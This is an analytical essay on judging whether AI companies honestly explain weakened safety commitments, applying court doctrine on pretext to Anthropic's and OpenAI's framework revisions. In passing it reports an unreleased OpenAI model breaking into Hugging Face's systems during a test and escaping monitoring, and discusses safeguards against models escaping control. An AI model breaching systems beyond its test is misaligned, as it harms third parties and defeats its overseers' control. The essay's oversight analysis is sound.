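Employees often explain a revision more fully than the company does, as Karnofsky did in his personal post on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Such a post belongs in the file under its author's name and date. It counts as the company's explanation only if the company adopts it, for example by publishing it, by referring readers to it for an explanation of the change, or by having someone with the power to stop the change endorse it on the company's behalf. If the company adopts the post months later, the post counts as the company's explanation only from that date.

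The rule applies even when the author led the work, as Karnofsky did. That may seem too strict, but a company should not benefit from a persuasive post while remaining free to disown it. The rule also protects the company by keeping an employee's careless remark from becoming its official position. Even if the company never adopts an employee's post from the week of the revision, the post can show that a reason the company gives later was already circulating internally.

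### Anthropic's clarifications of April 2026

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic published version 3.1. It said readers had pointed out two places where the wording could be clearer.

One was the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Version 3.0 had referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specifies the first. This is an elaboration, because the original phrase was already about progress and did not mention researchers. But progress also depends on things like computing power, so a model would probably double researchers' productivity before it doubled progress. Anyone who had read the threshold as being about productivity now has a weaker commitment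 than they thought.

The other clarification was that Anthropic remains free to pause development when the policy does not require it to. Anthropic noted that this was already true under version 3.0, so this is also an elaboration. It is not a new answer to critics of the decision to drop the pause commitment, because being free to pause is different from promising to, and Anthropic gave no further reason here for dropping the promise.

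Anthropic gave the new wording a version number, a date and a redline, so it is clear when the wording took effect. The observer should still classify each edit separately, because Zhu found other material changes in the same revision.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before the company uses any model with "High" capability internally at large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards, breaking its framework and the California law that requires developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy",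 the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

OpenAI had already given this reading before the accusation, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, dated 5 February. In a note there, OpenAI explained that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and set out what it had meant. OpenAI could have edited the page since, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also placed the note in the release report when she covered the dispute on 10 February.

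OpenAI's reading is therefore part of its original explanation of the release. A spokesperson later told Nolan that substitute tests and internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. That statement elaborates on the original explanation, because OpenAI had already disclosed in the system card that it lacked robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes.

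OpenAI published the framework's wording in April 2025 but stated this interpretation of it almost ten months later, in the same document that announced a model for which the interpretation mattered. That document also acknowledged that OpenAI's internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks, so its compliance probably depended on the interpretation.

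The 2025 text gives some support to OpenAI's reading. In the risk column of the framework's table of risks and required safeguards, OpenAI described the danger of a model escaping its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and the misalignment safeguards are meant to address that danger. But the requirement itself has no such condition. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement adds little. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

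The critics' reading is the more natural one, so the observer should record OpenAI's interpretation as an addition to the 2025 text, but note that the phrase in the risk column is the best evidence that OpenAI had meant it all along. The same caution applies to Anthropic. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating its policy, which could be read as requiring such an update. Anthropic considered the new test better and promised to clarify ambiguities proactively in future. The Midas Project similarly argued that if OpenAI's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

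California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. It was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new version can settle what OpenAI requires from then on, but to show what it meant in April 2025, OpenAI would have to produce a draft or an email from that time.

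## Step three: test whether the stated reasons could support the change

Larkfield originally said it dropped the outside tests because the last three had found nothing its own testers had missed. Before asking whether Larkfield meant this, the observer can ask whether it is a good enough reason for the change. American courts regularly ask this about government agencies' decisions. The question can help expose a false explanation, because people who choose a reason for how it sounds may not check whether it fits what they did.

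### Four ways an explanation can fail

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which close around a passenger without buckling. In 1981, after a change of president, the road safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. The agency had expected many cars to have airbags, but carmakers now planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The agency argued that if owners detached them, the rule would cost a great deal and might save few lives.

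All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, because the problem with detachable belts was not a reason to reject airbags. Five also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, because an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while a driver has to remember to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip.

The Court listed four ways an agency's decision can fail. The agency may have relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Its explanation may contradict the evidence it had, or be too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

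Larkfield might have ignored the possibility that its own testers were thorough because they knew outsiders would check their work. Its explanation would contradict the evidence if the third report listed a flaw that the staff had missed. A claim by Larkfield that outside testing makes models more dangerous would be implausible.

The first failure is harder to apply to Larkfield, because Congress has not told the company what to consider. The nearest equivalent is what the company has said it will base its decisions on. If Larkfield promised to set safeguards according to risk alone, a launch date is a wrong factor. But a company that openly cites the launch date fails this part of the test, when it could have passed by concealing the launch date and citing three test reports. An observer should therefore count an admitted commercial reason against the decision but in favour of the company's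 honesty.

### What an agency owes when it changes its mind

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court considered what an agency must explain when it reverses a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on air. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it later applied the new policy to two awards shows on Fox. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency does not need a better justification for changing a policy than for adopting one in the first place. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

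Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should also have to answer the question "Why did you change?" A reason for the new policy doesn't explain the change if it was just as good when the agency chose the old one. The majority was content to infer from a deliberate change that the agency believed the new policy was better. That may be enough for a court deciding whether a policy is lawful, but Breyer's question is more useful to an observer trying to find out whether an AI company believed its reasons.

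In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a 2011 Department of Labor rule that reversed a decades-old policy with almost no explanation. Since 1978 the department had accepted that car dealers did not owe overtime pay to service advisers, the employees who discuss repairs with customers, and dealers had built their pay plans around this. The Court said that a short explanation might be enough in other circumstances, but not after decades of reliance.

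Under the current form of the rule, set out in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a court asks whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it knew this and gave good reasons. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the evidence it wanted and then rejected their applications. An appeals court agreed, calling this a "surprise switcheroo", but the Supreme Court unanimously found no unlawful change of position. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the appeals court had too readily treated ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as a definite position. The Supreme Court also held that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization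 For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

Safety frameworks also contain many caveats. Someone who read "we may consider pausing" as a promise to pause is in much the same position as the e-cigarette makers, and should not accuse the company of reversing itself when it doesn't pause. But the comparison no longer holds if Larkfield's executives spent a year telling customers that "may" meant "will", and Larkfield cannot then fairly rely on the caveat.

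### Five questions for a revised framework

These cases suggest five questions to ask about each weakened commitment. Larkfield could have answered all of them in a page.

| Question | Where it comes from | A good answer from Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company admit the weakening? | *Fox*, *White Lion* | "We promised outside testing and are withdrawing that promise." |
| Which earlier belief proved wrong, or what has changed since? | *Fox*, especially Breyer's dissent | "We expected outsiders to find flaws that our staff would miss." |
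| What evidence did it cite? | *State Farm* | "Here are the three reports, with every flaw listed." |
| Did it consider a narrower change? | *State Farm* | "We considered ten days instead of thirty, but setting up access takes most of that time." |
| Did it address those who relied on the promise? | *Fox*, *Encino* | "Customers who signed because of the outside tests may cancel." |

A company can answer the second question without admitting a mistake, as the road safety agency did when it explained that carmakers had changed their plans.

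### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is a good case for these questions because OpenAI published an announcement, a twelve-item changelog (which left out some changes) and an introduction explaining the revision. The introduction gave four general reasons: more capable models would need safeguards planned in advance, faster releases would need automated tests, more companies were building advanced models, and OpenAI had learned from experience.

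Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was happy overall to see an update.

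One of the most criticised changes was a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer creates a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

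OpenAI was fairly open that it could now require less of itself. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions. The changelog is less clear. Its eleventh item begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk" and describes an approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards", so someone who read only the changelog would not learn that the requirements could be reduced.

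OpenAI argued that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is a sensible argument about misuse, because blocking criminals at OpenAI prevents fewer attacks if they can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere. OpenAI did not identify an earlier belief that had proved wrong, though the growing number of developers is at least a change in circumstances. It also gave no example of a careless rival, but this is a small fault because the clause covers something that may never happen.

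The larger problem is that the clause covers more than the stated reason supports. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards across a whole capability area, including those its framework requires against a model that causes harm on its own initiative. A rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model less likely to do that. The clause also applies when a rival might "develop or release" a dangerous model, although OpenAI mentioned only releases in the announcement and the changelog. Criminals cannot ordinarily use a model that its developer has not released. A clause limited to misuse and to released models would have matched the argument, and OpenAI did not explain why it needed a broader one.

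The first condition should rule out most of the adjustments that the argument doesn't support, since weakening safeguards against a misbehaving model would probably increase the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself. OpenAI also did not address people who had relied on the stricter policy, although it warned them before using the clause.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure "really governs their decisions". The text partly supports him, since a company worried about losing customers would want a clause like this. But such a company would have less reason to promise to say publicly whenever it used the clause, so the conditions are modest evidence that OpenAI took its stated reason seriously.

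### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. It rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI warned that such a model could be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and interfering with democracy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and said it would rely instead on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

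OpenAI disclosed this in both the announcement and the changelog. It was less direct about the practical effect. OpenAI would no longer assess models for this danger before releasing them, as Goldman and Kahn reported in their first sentence.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It had introduced these five criteria in the same revision. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not specify which of these persuasion failed. Severity was probably the main one, because OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people to be killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI also said that many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws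 on labelling AI-generated content.

This reason could support the change. Propaganda rarely kills thousands of people directly, and voters can sometimes undo its effects. But OpenAI had described extreme persuasion as a catastrophic danger sixteen months earlier, and it did not explain why it no longer thought so. Under *Fox*, an agency that contradicted its own earlier findings would owe a fuller explanation. Applying new criteria is not enough, because OpenAI chose the criteria too. However, OpenAI noted that it drew them partly from Meta's framework, which makes it less likely that it designed them to exclude persuasion.

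OpenAI also had a milder option than removing persuasion from the framework, much as the road safety agency could have required airbags. The revision created "Research Categories" for dangers that did not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks there. It explained that it could not fully study them without classified information, and that physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, make such weapons hard to build. It did not explain why it left persuasion out of these categories.

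Critics focused on the danger itself. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said children and people in authoritarian states were especially vulnerable. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them.

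The best defence came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so it was reasonable to handle it through the terms of service. This is a better argument than OpenAI's, but an observer should not credit OpenAI with a reason that someone else supplied. Besides, difficulty of measurement is a reason to put persuasion in the Research Categories rather than drop it, because OpenAI created them partly for capabilities that nobody could yet measure rigorously. Only the claim that persuasion is not severe enough supports dropping it, and OpenAI barely explained that claim.

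OpenAI later made an argument similar to the researcher's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 for complying with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation among its main risks and argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing before it. In 2025 OpenAI had already mentioned investigating misuse, but its original explanation did not make the comparison with testing. The listing does not show that OpenAI has changed its mind about severity, because this document sets a far lower bar, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

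Neither change looks like an obvious pretext. An observer could usefully ask OpenAI which criterion persuasion failed to meet and why persuasion did not become a Research Category. OpenAI could answer both questions without revealing anything confidential.

### What OpenAI has published since

By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a third version of the framework, though it had been promising changes since the summer. In July, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training, tighter monitoring and plans to "evolve" the framework.

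That announcement explains much better which earlier belief proved wrong. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every model using tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had underestimated the model that escaped. OpenAI had little choice but to explain itself after a public breach, and companies find it easier to explain tightening a rule than loosening one. Still, OpenAI can evidently describe a mistaken belief in a few sentences when it wants to.

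In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it released the model under the existing framework, as it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Neither document explains why OpenAI had not updated the framework first. *White Lion* advises against calling this a broken promise, because "expect" is weaker than "will", but OpenAI still should have briefly explained it to readers. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause about careless rivals.

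Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November it described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*. When a new version of the framework appears, observers should compare it with the 2025 text, because posts about new safeguards do not show which old commitments remain.

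### How much to demand

In *Thin Rationality Review*, the legal scholars Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue that courts already ask too much of agencies when they take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning under *State Farm*. In their view, agencies often have excellent reasons to make decisions that would look inaccurate or arbitrary under ideal conditions, because agencies have limited time, information and money. Gersen and Vermeule would have courts uphold a decision that rests on reasons, without checking whether the reasons are scientifically sound.

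Larkfield, for example, had to choose a number of days, and no study could have proved that thirty was better than twenty-five or forty. Dropping the tests without first studying whether they kept the staff alert might also be sensible, if the study would cost more than the tests. AI companies write rules for dangers that nobody has yet seen, so they have to make many decisions like this. Demanding too much justification also has drawbacks, as the SEC's 179 pages on share buybacks suggest.

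Their argument is about when a court should overturn a decision, which an observer doesn't do, but it is still a reason not to treat every gap in an explanation as suspicious. Lack of time and money can excuse a company for not running a study or comparing every alternative. It is a poor excuse for not admitting that a commitment is weaker or not naming the belief that changed, since each takes only a sentence. So an observer can be lenient about evidence and alternatives but still insist on those two statements.

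### Why poor reasoning is weak evidence of pretext

The Court in *State Farm* did not find that the road safety agency had lied. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought the agency's new view was related to the election of a president from a different party, and that this was a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising the rule. Honest people may argue badly because they are hurried or overconfident, or because they find the conclusion so obvious that they barely explain it.

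A pretext can also be well argued. In a 2019 case about the census, the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could support the government's decision but still found that the stated reason was contrived. If Larkfield's chief executive wants the thirty days back, he can hire lawyers to write a memo that answers all five questions. The head of safety, who sincerely thinks the tests are useless, might write two careless paragraphs, which would look worse than the memo to anyone who judged only the reasoning.

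A failure is evidence of pretext only to the extent that insincere companies fail in that way more often than sincere ones. Leaving out a narrower alternative probably means little, since honest authors often do it. A conflict with the company's own evidence means more. If Larkfield's third report listed a flaw that its staff had missed, executives who were relying on the reports should have noticed. They may have read carelessly or seen what they hoped to see, but the announcement would no longer be a reliable account of how they decided.

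A change that goes further than its stated reason is an intermediate case. OpenAI may have drafted its clause about rivals broadly out of habit, to avoid having to predict every situation, or because it wanted more freedom than its argument justified. An observer cannot tell which from the wording, but can ask why a rival's carelessness should ever affect the safeguards that stop OpenAI's own model from acting against its instructions.

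## Step four: decide who must prove what

If Larkfield's third test report does list a flaw that its own testers missed, the observer still has to decide how much more evidence an accusation of pretext needs, and whether critics must prove the pretext or Larkfield must disprove it. American courts have worked on these questions for more than fifty years, mostly in cases where employees claim that the stated reason for firing them was a cover for discrimination.

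### Three stages of a dismissal case

Employers rarely admit that they fired or rejected someone because of race. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out how to prove that motive with indirect evidence. An aircraft manufacturer had laid off Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist. He protested against the company's treatment of black workers, once by helping to block the roads to its plant with stalled cars. When the company later advertised for mechanics, it turned him down and said the protest was the reason.

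The Court divided such cases into three stages. First, Green had to show basic facts that called for an explanation, and he did: he was a qualified black applicant, and the company kept looking for mechanics after rejecting him. The company then had to give a lawful reason for rejecting him, and the illegal protest was one. Finally, Green was entitled to a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept white employees who did comparable things.

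The Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026) is an ordinary recent example. Brandon Holloway coordinated waste removal for the company. In 2020 it gave him its mildest form of discipline for asking suppliers for quotes without going through the procurement department. In August 2022 it found that he had charged about $100 of petrol and a $115 dinner for himself to his company card. That November internal auditors accused him of contacting suppliers directly again, and in December the company fired him. He sued for racial discrimination.

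The trial court accepted that Holloway had passed the first stage. Procter & Gamble passed the second by producing documents showing the violations. Holloway lost at the third stage. He said the company treated colleagues of another race more leniently, but he conceded his evidence was "based off of how I feel" and what other people felt. He admitted misusing the card. He argued that his second contact with suppliers had not broken the rules, but the appeals court held that his interpretation of company policy did not show that the company's reason was a pretext.

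In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer at the second stage must produce evidence of a clear and reasonably specific reason for its decision, but need not persuade the court that this was the real one. The employee has the burden of persuasion throughout. She can meet it by showing that discrimination was the more likely motive or that the employer's explanation is not believable.

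### When the stated reason is false

*Burdine* left open what happens when the employee disproves the employer's reason but has little other evidence of discrimination. A halfway house in Missouri had demoted and then fired Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor, supposedly for serious and repeated violations of its rules. The trial judge did not believe this, because managers had overlooked similar or worse violations by Hicks's colleagues. But he thought the managers might have pushed Hicks out because of a personal grudge, and that Hicks had not proved race was the reason.

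In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the judge could decide this way. A judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. Justice Souter objected that this would help employers who lie, because an employee would have to guess at and refute reasons the employer had never given.

*Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) established that an employer's false reason, together with the basic facts from the first stage, can still be enough to prove discrimination. The company said it had fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for keeping inaccurate attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and that a manager had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. A jury found age discrimination, but an appeals court threw out the verdict. The Supreme Court unanimously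 restored it. The Court reasoned that people often lie to cover up guilt, and that once the employer's explanation has failed, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left. A false reason would not be enough if the evidence plainly revealed some other lawful reason, or if the employee had raised only weak doubt about the employer's reason and there was strong evidence that the employer had not discriminated.

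An observer who disproves Larkfield's stated reason is in much the same position as the judge in Hicks's case. Proving that the reports did not lead to the decision does not prove that the approaching launch did. The launch is the obvious alternative, but Larkfield may have quarrelled with the outside laboratory or suspected it of leaking.

### Mistakes that the employer believed

A reason can also be factually wrong without being a pretext. Under the honest-belief rule, an employer who sincerely acted on a mistaken reason has not used a pretext, even if the mistake was foolish. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a manufacturer suspected an employee on leave after knee surgery of exaggerating her condition, had her filmed, and fired her for fraud based on the footage. The company could have investigated more carefully, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in its favor because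 the employee had not shown that her managers disbelieved their own explanation.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), holding that an employer who claims an honest belief must show that it reasonably relied on particular facts it had when it made the decision. Without a requirement like this, an employer could escape liability by insisting that it believed something it had never checked.

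Larkfield's chief executive may have seen only a one-page summary of the third report that didn't mention the flaw. If so, he was wrong about the tests but honest about his reason. If he had the full report and chose not to open it, the Sixth Circuit's version would protect him less.

A company that honestly believed a convenient claim wasn't using it as a pretext, but may still have engaged in motivated reasoning, so the observer should record how carefully the company checked the claim. Careless checking is weak evidence of lying but fairly good evidence of wishful thinking, especially if the company checks inconvenient claims thoroughly.

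### Whether to keep the stages

Judges have cited *McDonnell Douglas* in more than 57,000 opinions, but a growing number of judges want to abandon it. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard than anyone else at the first stage. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, attacked the whole test. He argued that judges had invented it, and that its third stage requires employees to prove more than the Civil Rights Act does. Under the Act, an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was one of its real reasons, as long as race or another forbidden motive also played a part.

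On 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from a former medical school dean who wanted it to overrule the McDonnell Douglas test. The Court did not even ask the other side to respond, according to Sheridan and Myers (2026) in *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*.

Lower courts disagree about how strictly to apply the test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* (2025), the Fourth and Tenth Circuits have cited Thomas and Gorsuch in relaxing the pretext stage. They allowed trials for a professor who said her university paid her less than male colleagues, and for a worker whose employer refused him extra-legroom airline seats for a medical condition and then fired him. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits already let employees skip the stages and present all their evidence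 together. The Fifth Circuit kept the test in Holloway's case because its precedents required it, but two of the three judges wrote separately that the test is wrong and that they would welcome a chance to reconsider it.

When reaching a conclusion, the observer does better to weigh all the evidence together. Larkfield's account may have five small oddities, none of which would discredit it alone. The announcement may also be partly true, and an observer focused on proving it false could miss good evidence of a second motive. But the stages are still useful for deciding when to start an inquiry and when to let the company answer.

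### The census case

The fullest example of a court finding pretext comes from outside employment law. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would include a citizenship question for every household. The only reason he gave in his memo was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and immigrants' groups sued because they feared that households with noncitizens would not return the form, so some states could lose federal money and seats in Congress.

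The Census Bureau predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1% and recommended using existing government records instead. Ross found the prediction inconclusive and decided to use both the question and the records. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts and the four other conservative justices on the U.S. Supreme Court held that the choice was reasonable and that Ross had reasonably explained it.

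Roberts then left the other conservatives and joined the four liberal justices in finding that the explanation did not match how Ross had made the decision. In his dissent, Justice Thomas answered most of the evidence.

| What the majority relied on | What Thomas answered |
|---|---|
| Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggests that he was then thinking about voting rights. | New cabinet secretaries often arrive with plans, and Ross may have had several reasons. |
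| Ross's policy director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked whether Ross could act without a request. | The director probably thought the data would also help with security and immigration. |
| Commerce staff suggested the voting-rights request, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. | The division's acting head drafted the request, and five other Justice Department lawyers reviewed it. |
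| The request drew heavily on Commerce's contributions, and asked for a census question instead of simply for better data. | The request explained why census data would be more suitable. |
| The Justice Department refused to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau. | The Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of the request. |

The policy director also did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". This is probably the most damaging evidence, because someone who has to find a rationale for a decision already under way, without knowing why it is being made, is not reporting the real reason.

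Roberts accepted that no single step was improper. Officials may start with a policy in mind and look for support, and a court may not reject their stated reason just because they also had unstated ones. But Ross had given only one reason, and Roberts concluded that it "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the decision back to the department for a better explanation, and two weeks later the administration dropped the question.

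The Court never said what Ross's real reason was, and it did not need to, because federal agencies have a duty to give genuine reasons. Hicks, by contrast, had to prove a particular forbidden motive. Late in the case, the challengers presented files from the hard drives of Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist who had died. Howe's *Opinion analysis* describes their argument that the files showed the question was meant to give white people and Republicans an advantage in elections. The government called this a conspiracy theory, and the Court decided the case without relying on the files.

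### The fight over the internal documents

Courts require a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they look beyond the record an agency had when it decided and examine officials' thinking. In the census case, the government first submitted a record that included the Justice Department's request. Ross then added a memo acknowledging that he had been considering the citizenship question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it.

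The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, agreed and ordered the government to complete it. At the same hearing, he allowed the challengers to seek evidence outside the record. He later ordered Ross and John Gore, the acting head of the Civil Rights Division, to answer questions under oath. The Supreme Court stopped the questioning of Ross but not of Gore.

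In its final decision, the Court held that Furman had allowed the search for outside evidence too early, when he should only have ordered the government to complete its record. But the government had then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which the Court thought largely justified the search. Thomas replied that even those pages showed no bad faith, only that Ross had wanted the question before he settled on the voting-rights reason.

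Almost everything in the table above came out through this process. Anyone who read only Ross's memo in March 2018 would have seen one department acting on an ordinary request from another, with a reasonable discussion of the drawbacks. Observers of an AI company usually have nothing better to go on than a similar explanation from the company itself.

### The presumption of good faith

Thomas, whom Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joined, complained that the Court had never before cancelled an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. Courts presume that officials acted properly, and he thought that if two views of the evidence are equally plausible, they should choose the one without bad faith. He pointed out that Ross had changed his plan after hearing the Bureau's objections. He warned that a judge who distrusted the administration could arrange the facts into "an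 eye-catching conspiracy web", and he predicted that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext.

Justice Alito thought the courts should not have reviewed the decision at all. In his view, judges had no authority to ask whether the reasons Ross gave were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

Alito's objection concerns the powers of judges, so it does not apply to an observer. Thomas based the presumption on respect for another branch of government, whose officers swear an oath to uphold the Constitution, and a private company has no claim to that respect. But his warning that a distrustful judge could arrange facts on a corkboard to suggest a conspiracy is relevant here too. Larkfield's executives exchange thousands of messages, meet investors every month and are nearly always preparing some launch, so a hostile reader can find a suspicious pattern around any decision.

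Other grounds support a weaker presumption in favour of companies. An accusation of lying can damage honest people, and companies that expect to be accused will explain less. The observer should therefore accept a stated reason until there is specific evidence against it. But when the evidence is evenly balanced, the observer can leave the question open instead of giving the company the benefit of the doubt, as Thomas would.

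### Two courts on the Pentagon's reasons

In 2026 two federal courts examined the government's reasons for acting against Anthropic, and they disagreed. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, and Lin ruled that it had failed. This is a heavier burden than employers have under *Burdine*. She also found that the government's security reasons "appear pretextual", partly because the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote two days later that the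 two sides were "very close" to a deal. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. The government said it would appeal Lin's ruling, and Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both courts were testing the government's reasons, so neither ruling is evidence of whether Anthropic explains its own decisions honestly.

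### What an observer should borrow

Observers can first borrow a threshold from Green's case. Green had to show only a few facts, but ones that an employer without a forbidden motive would usually be able to explain. Nearly every weakening of a commitment saves an AI company time or money, so showing that a change did this is not enough. The observer should also have at least one specific fact that the stated reason does not explain well, such as the flaw in Larkfield's third report. A silent change usually doesn't qualify, because people who write changelogs often miss things.

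The threshold should be the same for every company, just as *Ames* made it the same for every employee. Observers should not require less evidence against a company because they already distrust it. Thomas accused Furman of doing something similar, because Furman had given weight to the claim that the current Justice Department showed little interest in enforcing the Voting Rights Act. Observers can consider a company's record, just as the Court in *McDonnell Douglas* allowed Green to use evidence of his employer's general treatment of black workers. But they should count that record as one piece of evidence and still complete the first stage.

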